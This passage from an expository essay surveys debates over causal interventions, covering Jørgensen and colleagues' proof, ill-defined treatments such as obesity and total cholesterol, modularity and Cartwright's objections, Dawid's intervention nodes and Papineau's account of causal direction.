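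Dropping D4 doesn't help Omar and Sofia, because A→B and B→A both join every pair. Jørgensen and colleagues don't expect the rule without D3 to be useful. They include it only to show that the other requirements don't imply D3.

The simplicity rule is closest to ordinary experimental practice. Suppose a study pays inactive people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week, and they start exercising to offset the harm. The study no longer shows the effect of smoking, and a natural explanation is that smoking plus exercise is not the simplest way to take up smoking.

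But people can disagree about what is simplest. In another example, someone picks one of six positions at random. Positions 1 to 3 are on the left, and only the odd-numbered positions win a reward. Going left therefore wins two times out of three, and a model with an arrow from side to reward predicts the same rate when someone is made to go left. The model is valid if the simplest way to go left is to pick at random among the three left positions. If the simplest way is to walk the shortest distance, the person always goes to position 2 and never wins, which refutes the model.

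This resembles an older approach in philosophy. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis held that "if p had happened, q would have happened" is true if q holds in the world most similar to ours in which p happens. Pearl presented structural models as a way to avoid judging similarity between worlds. Jørgensen and colleagues reply that deciding which action counts as do(x) requires the same judgement. Measuring similarity by the number of interventions needed in the model would make the account circular again.

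Janzing and Mejia proposed in 2024 that a graph should count as causal relative to a set of actions if each action changes how exactly one variable depends on its parents, and every variable has at least one such action. Jørgensen and colleagues find the last condition too strict. Perhaps nobody can change how an outcome responds to a treatment, but that stability makes the graph useful for predicting the treatment's effect.

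In practice, experimental protocols and shared habits restrict what counts as an intervention. If researchers publish their method of randomisation before a trial, they can't easily dismiss an unwelcome result as a botched intervention. The proof is therefore less of a problem for ordinary trials than for fields without such protocols and habits.

### Obesity and total cholesterol

Some variables can be set in more than one way. Wang and colleagues cite obesity, defined as a body mass index above 30, as the classic ill-defined treatment, an argument the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman made in 2008. People can lose weight by dieting, exercising, having surgery or taking up smoking, and these affect lifespan differently. "The effect of obesity on mortality" therefore has no single value until someone specifies how weight changes. In potential outcomes terms, this violates consistency,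 because a person may have several different outcomes at the same weight.

Total cholesterol, an example from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines (2004), makes the problem easy to calculate. It is the sum of two components, LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. In the version by Jørgensen and colleagues, LDL and HDL are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and heart disease, measured as a score, equals 2 × LDL − HDL plus noise. Raising total cholesterol by 1 can then have very different results:

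| Way of raising total cholesterol by 1 | Change in average heart disease score |
|---|---|
| Raise LDL by 1 | +2 |
| Raise HDL by 1 | −1 |
| Raise each by 0.5 | +0.5 |

In observational data, the regression slope of heart disease on total cholesterol is 0.5, because people whose total is one unit higher have, on average, half a unit more of each component. A model with an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease therefore predicts the effect of an intervention correctly only if the intervention splits the change equally between the two components.

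Reversing the arrow also fails. A model in which heart disease causes total cholesterol predicts that raising the heart disease score by 1 raises cholesterol by 1/6. But raising LDL by 0.5 raises the heart disease score by 1 and cholesterol by 0.5. Under the rule that drops D2, this counts as an intervention on heart disease and refutes the model. A graph without an arrow fails too, because the two variables are correlated. Under that rule, then, no causal graph over these two variables alone is valid.

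Adding variables together is sometimes justified. If LDL and HDL had the same effect, only their total would matter, whichever one an action changed. A model with just the total could then be valid even if the available actions change both components at once and the more detailed model fails for that reason.

The question of what would happen if a language model were more honest is ambiguous in the same way, because different ways of training for honesty could have different side effects. By contrast, a researcher can directly set the activation of a single unit in an artificial neural network, and the network's design already determines which units feed into which.

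### Interventions nobody can carry out

For Pearl, do(x) gets its meaning from the model. Anyone with the equations can replace one and calculate the result, whether or not an action in the world could make the same change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a *setting* intervention and contrasts it with definitions that require an intervention to be possible in some sense.

Requiring interventions to be practically possible would be too strict. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but nobody can alter the moon's pull, and moving another massive object to shift the moon would probably disturb the tides directly. Newton's theory still predicts what the tides would be if the moon's pull alone were different, and Woodward considers this sufficient for a causal claim. This view also answers Cartwright's complaint that interventionists confuse causation with one way of testing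 for it, since a causal claim can be true even when the test is impossible, and passive observations can support it.

Placing no requirement on interventions may be too permissive. One can write an equation in which an animal's species, kitten or lizard, determines whether it is warm-blooded, and then set the species. Some philosophers accept that being a kitten causes warm blood. Others reply that we have no coherent idea of changing the same animal from a lizard into a kitten, and that a clearer claim would name the genes involved. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin raised similar doubts about treating race or gender as a cause. Even Pearl sees a limit, writing that if a model includes the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing remains outside the model to intervene.

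Pearl argued in 2019 that do(x) is useful even for obesity and cholesterol, because it has implications for actions that people can take. For example, if a diet affects mortality only by changing body weight, then its effect on weight and the effect of weight on mortality together predict its effect on mortality. A trial can test this prediction.

This is a good reply to the charge that such effects are meaningless. But the prediction depends on the diet affecting mortality in no other way, which Hernán doubts. The reply fails for total cholesterol. A drug that raises HDL and a diet that raises LDL can change the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on heart disease, so no single value of do(total cholesterol) predicts both.

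### Can one equation change alone?

Even when do(X = 1) has a clear meaning, predicting its effects requires modularity, the assumption that the other equations stay the same. Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defended this assumption in 1999 as part of what it means for equations to be causal. If each equation describes a separate mechanism, it should be possible to disrupt one mechanism without disrupting the others.

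To see why this is attractive, keep the equation for rank in the worked example, but replace the one for income with the version found earlier by substituting for rank:

Y = 0.7X + 0.8Z + (0.6U_M + U_Y).

Everyone's income is the same as before, so no survey could distinguish the two systems. Suppose a firm promotes people by lottery. In the original system, each extra unit of rank adds 0.6 to income, but in the new one it adds nothing because rank no longer appears in the income equation. If the original predictions are correct, the new income equation no longer holds when someone intervenes on rank. Modularity therefore identifies the system that represents the causes correctly.

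Nancy Cartwright replied that many real causal systems are not modular. In a car's carburettor, one of her examples, the shape of a single chamber helps determine several flows of air and fuel. Reshaping the chamber to change one flow also changes the equations for the others, although each flow has ordinary causes.

One answer is to include the shape of the carburettor's chamber as a variable with arrows to all the flows, so that reshaping the chamber is an intervention on its shape and not on any single flow. Another is that someone can intervene from outside the machine, for instance by injecting fuel. These answers work for the carburettor, but they show only that *some* modular intervention is conceivable, whereas a policymaker is limited to the interventions available, which may not be modular.

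Social reforms often change more than one equation. Suppose employers promote people who have more schooling than average, so that

M = 0.5(X − average schooling) + U_M.

Average schooling in the survey is 0, so the data look the same as in the original example. An extra year of schooling for one person still adds 0.7 to that person's income. An extra year for everyone adds only 0.4, because nobody's rank changes. The original equation for rank therefore holds when one person gets more schooling, but not when a reform gives everyone the same increase.

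Randomised trials can fail in this way too. Papineau notes that patients may be anxious about being assigned a drug at random, and that this anxiety could disable a mechanism that works in the general population.

Hausman and Woodward also used modularity to argue for the Markov condition, and Cartwright rejected that step as well. In Cartwright's best-known counterexample, a factory runs a chemical process that works 80% of the time and releases a pollutant whenever it works. The product and the pollutant remain perfectly correlated even when we look only at the occasions when the factory runs the process. In an SCM, they share a noise term, which is whatever determines whether the process works. The noise terms are then not independent, so the Markov condition is not guaranteed.

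### Dawid's intervention nodes

The statistician Philip Dawid warns against reading causes into a graph that only encodes independences. Equivalent graphs such as Z→X and X→Z have no causal content until someone specifies how data from passive observation relate to data from interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues note that Dawid considers it a strong assumption that a graph exists that describes this relation correctly.

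Dawid's alternative puts the intervention in the graph. A node F_X, with an arrow into schooling X, is "idle" when schooling arises in the usual way and equals x when a policy fixes schooling at x. F_X is a decision, so it has no probability distribution. The graph for the worked example then makes two claims that compare the population with and without the policy:

- Wealth Z is independent of F_X, so the policy doesn't change anyone's family wealth.
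- Income Y is independent of F_X given X and Z. Among people with the same schooling and wealth, incomes have the same distribution whether or not a policy fixed their schooling.

The adjustment formula follows in two steps:

P(y | F_X = x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z, F_X = x) P(z | F_X = x)

= Σ_z P(y | x, z, F_X = idle) P(z | F_X = idle).

The first line holds because the policy sets schooling to x, and the second applies the two independence claims. The last line uses only passive data.

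The extra node also distinguishes graphs that were equivalent without it. F_X→X←Z is a v-structure, which makes wealth (Z) independent of the policy (F_X). In F_X→X→Z, wealth depends on the policy but is independent of it given schooling (X). Data collected with and without the policy can show which graph is wrong.

Dawid keeps much of Pearl's framework, including d-separation, the back-door formula and the rules of do-calculus. Pearl also sometimes draws intervention nodes, as Dawid does. But Dawid gives up structural equations and potential outcomes. Wang and colleagues describe Dawid's approach as causal reasoning that stays entirely within the observable world. It therefore can't be used to work out what a particular person would have earned with less schooling.

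One benefit is that not every variable needs an intervention node. A researcher studying obesity can attach nodes to diet and exercise programmes and leave body weight without one. But each node has to stand for an action specified in advance. An analyst repeats Sofia's mistake by deciding afterwards that a policy counts as setting F_X only if the independences held.

### Causal direction without interventions

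Papineau asks what makes an arrow point one way and not the other, rather than which actions count as interventions. In Papineau's view, defining causation by interventions doesn't explain this, because an intervention is just a cause that someone has arranged to be uncorrelated with the outcome's other causes.

Papineau proposes that X causes Y if X is an ancestor of Y in a system of deterministic laws that have a recursive order and independent noise terms. The laws alone have no direction, because equations can be rearranged, so the direction comes from the independence of the noise. In the worked example, schooling (X) is determined by wealth (Z) and noise through X = Z + U_X, and the noise is independent of wealth. Rearranging gives Z = X − U_X, where the noise is not independent of schooling because it is part of schooling.

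Two variables in such a system can be dependent only if they share some noise, so Reichenbach's common cause principle holds for them. The system does not guarantee faithfulness, but Papineau does not see this as an objection, because he thinks causation consists in the laws and not in the correlations they produce.

In a well-known puzzle, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen since 1800, so they are correlated across years although neither affects the other. Papineau replies that this correlation is not the kind that indicates causation, because the laws behind the figures connect each quantity's value to its own value the year before, not to the other quantity's value in the same year.

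Quantum mechanics is harder to reconcile with the account, because the account requires deterministic laws and because measurements on two entangled particles can be correlated in a way that no state of their common source can explain. Papineau argues that such correlations appear only under carefully controlled conditions, and that everyday events behave as if the laws were deterministic.

A more serious difficulty is that independent noise doesn't always determine a causal direction. Linear equations with normal noise fit equally well in both directions, so a system in which schooling causes wealth also meets the definition. Papineau accepts that such systems exist but would exclude them, for instance because their equations are not genuine laws or because they don't fit into larger systems with more variables. His account relies heavily on these exclusions to fix causal direction, and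 he leaves their full defence to a forthcoming book.
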